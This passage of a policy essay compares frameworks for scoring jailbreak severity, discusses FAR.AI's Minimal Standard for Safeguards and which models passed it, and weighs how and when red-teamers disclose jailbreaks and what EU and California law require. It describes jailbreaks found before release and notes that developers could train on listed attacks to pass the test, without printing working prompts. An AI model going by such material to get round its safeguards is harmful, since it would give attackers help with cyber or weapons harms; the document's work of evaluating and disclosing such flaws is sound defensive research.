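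The Forum uses the same four factors, with slightly different names, and scores each from zero to three. The table shows what the lowest and highest scores mean.

| Factor | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Lowest: nothing beyond existing tools. Highest: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | Lowest: nothing beyond existing tools and models. Highest: about as capable as the model without safeguards |
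| Breadth or scope | Lowest: one vulnerability. Higher scores for more kinds of target and task | Lowest: one action or target. Highest: at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | Higher scores as the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill | Lowest: an expert must steer. Highest: a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Lowest: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret. Highest: public, or nearly so | Lowest: needs great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure. Highest: anyone can look it up |

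The Forum groups the first two factors as severity and the last two as likelihood, then combines them into a rating from low to critical. If it publishes both parts along with the rating, readers can make the distinction that Anthropic's single number hides. Tom's Hardware also reports that capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the score, so an easy and widely known technique can't earn a high rating if it gives attackers nothing new. Developers shouldn't ignore a jailbreak that scores zero, but they can deal with it under their ordinary policies.

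Under the new definition of the highest capability gain, a jailbreak could fit two different scores. If a model has no unusual hacking ability even without safeguards, a jailbreak that removes all of them would fit the description of a three, because the model performs as well as the unguarded version, and also of a zero, because it does no better than existing tools. The Forum would have to say which comparison takes priority, especially because the capability gain score limits the other scores.

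Some of AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 worked across many requests and through long tasks, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact, so they would probably score high on both severity factors. But AISI had privileged access, which would lower the discovery score towards zero. From the separate scores, a reader could see that the technique was dangerous in itself but probably not widely available yet.

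The framework is still a first version. According to Business Standard, the Forum planned to test it on different jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advised against relying on it until then. Even with a finished version, the Forum's members would be rating flaws in their own products unless outsiders also assigned scores. It would also not cover help with biological or chemical weapons, where a novice may need many correct answers and "existing tools" include textbooks and laboratories.

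### A floor for the whole model

A severity score describes one jailbreak, whereas FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with their leaderboard, is a test of whether a model's safeguards reliably stop well-known attacks. It covers requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

A pass means that the model withstood a sample of static attacks, alone and in combination, but does not certify it as secure. Timm and colleagues point out that the standard omits some jailbreak methods, types of harm and failures other than misuse. They argue that a fail is more conclusive, because other companies already use publicly described defences that stop these attacks. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did.

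The standard's main strength is this difference between the two results. FAR.AI treats a clean test as ruling out one kind of negligence, not as proof of safety. A regulator could use the standard to block the worst systems without guaranteeing that the rest are safe, much as a car inspector uses a brake test to take the worst vehicles off the road.

A model can pass the floor and still have a critical jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol passed, although AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round before launch. A weak model might instead fail with hundreds of universal jailbreaks, yet each would score zero for capability gain because the model could only provide information that attackers could easily get elsewhere. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model would therefore want both results.

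The severity of a jailbreak falls when attackers get better tools, while the floor rises when researchers publish new attacks and developers adopt better defences. FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as the floor rises, so a report that a model "meets the Minimal Standard" should always give the version number.

Developers can pass a public floor by training a model on the listed techniques, without making it much better at resisting others. FAR.AI reduces this risk by combining its techniques at random, but a determined developer could still generate millions of combinations for training. Timm and colleagues suggest doing this to improve the safeguards. It would help the models, but it would also make the test less informative unless later versions include new techniques and the adaptive attacks that the first one leaves out.

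### What to disclose, to whom and when

The way someone reports a jailbreak can change its severity score. Under Anthropic's draft, the discoverability score is zero while a trusted researcher keeps the technique secret and reaches its maximum once the technique is public. Publishing the technique may therefore raise the severity rating by a whole level, even though the model's behavior has not changed.

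This is a strong reason for telling the developer first, but researchers often find that difficult. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Even FAR.AI, which tests many companies' models before release, has had uneven experiences. Companies listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone how long a fix should take and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave has an interest in this because FAR.AI depends on companies taking its findings seriously, but his complaint fits the dispute over Fable 5, where Amazon took its finding to Anthropic first and then to the government.

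Jailbreaks also tend to affect more than one company. Timm and colleagues found that some of their successful techniques worked consistently across models and types of harm. A researcher who tells only the company whose model they tested may leave the others exposed. The Frontier Model Forum runs a channel for its members to share information about threats, but its six members in June 2026 did not include the developer of Grok, the model that did worst in FAR.AI's test.

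#### The risk of spreading a technique

It is hard to defend publishing an exact prompt that still obtains dangerous help. Anyone could copy it, and other researchers benefit little from its publication if they can get it privately.

However, leaving out only the exact wording of the prompts may not be enough. FAR.AI's researchers built most of their attacks by writing new prompts around published ideas. A criminal with some skill could do the same with a research paper that describes an idea but omits its prompts. The danger of a general description depends on whether the idea is new. Saying that role-play sometimes works tells attackers nothing new in 2026, but the outline of a new method might give them most of what they need.

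Red-team reports can withhold test items to keep them out of the data on which developers train their models. If the items leaked, future models could score well because their training data included the answers. Gray Swan withholds its test items for this reason but publishes its results and methods.

#### The risk of unverifiable claims

Secrecy makes it easier to overstate or understate a finding. If a researcher claims on social media to have broken a model and the company replies that the output was harmless, readers have no way to judge who is right.

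An independent body could settle many such disputes without publishing the technique. The researcher would give the body the full method, and its staff would try to reproduce the result on the named version, test some variants and publish a verdict with a severity score. AISI and CAISI have the skills to do this. Their judgement would carry more weight than either side's if they published the conditions and numbers on the reporting list.

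Timm and colleagues published the success rates, the types of technique and two shortened examples, but gave the complete transcripts only to the companies concerned. Outsiders can check their reasoning and much of their method, but have to trust the researchers' account of individual answers.

#### Timing

Red-teamers who find a jailbreak should immediately give the developer the full technique, and should also give it to a government institute if the jailbreak could help someone cause mass casualties or attack critical systems. The public can wait for some of the information, but not indefinitely. If companies alone set the timetable, they can delay an embarrassing finding until the next model makes it irrelevant.

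Software security has dealt with the same conflict, and CSET suggests that AI testers learn from that field's rules on public disclosure. AI testers could also use a disclosure deadline agreed in advance. The deadline would have to allow for the type of repair, since Anthropic says it can often adjust a classifier within ten days but may need months for a new design.

If a company misses the deadline for fixing a software flaw, the researcher who found it may publish it to put pressure on the company. That would be reckless for a jailbreak that gives real help with a biological weapon. The researcher could instead publish that the jailbreak exists, which version it affects, how severe it is and how long the company has known. This still puts pressure on the company and warns customers, without revealing the technique. The researcher can publish the details once testers have confirmed that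 the fix also stops variants, though perhaps the details of the most dangerous techniques should never be published.

The Frontier Model Forum already has experts review its material on cyber threats before publication because of the risks, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream*. Such reviews are reasonable for attack methods, but they would be harder to justify for the number of hours testers worked or jailbreaks they found.

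### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now require developers to report some of this information. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on the risks and evaluations of each of their most capable models around the time of release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to say how far outside evaluators took part.

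METR (2025) has written a sample safety policy that draws mainly on the EU code and to a lesser extent on the Californian law, though it warns that the text may not fully comply with either. An older METR sample includes independent assessments before and after release, published reports on each model, and severity-based deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

These duties leave developers much freedom in how they describe a red-team evaluation. A developer could state in a public summary that no universal jailbreak was found in 1,000 hours, without giving the number of testers, the success criterion or the version tested. The AI Office may see more than the public does, which helps European regulators but not a customer choosing between two models. Rules on serious incidents mostly concern harm that has happened or nearly happened, so a developer probably has no duty to report a jailbreak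 that a researcher found and nobody misused.
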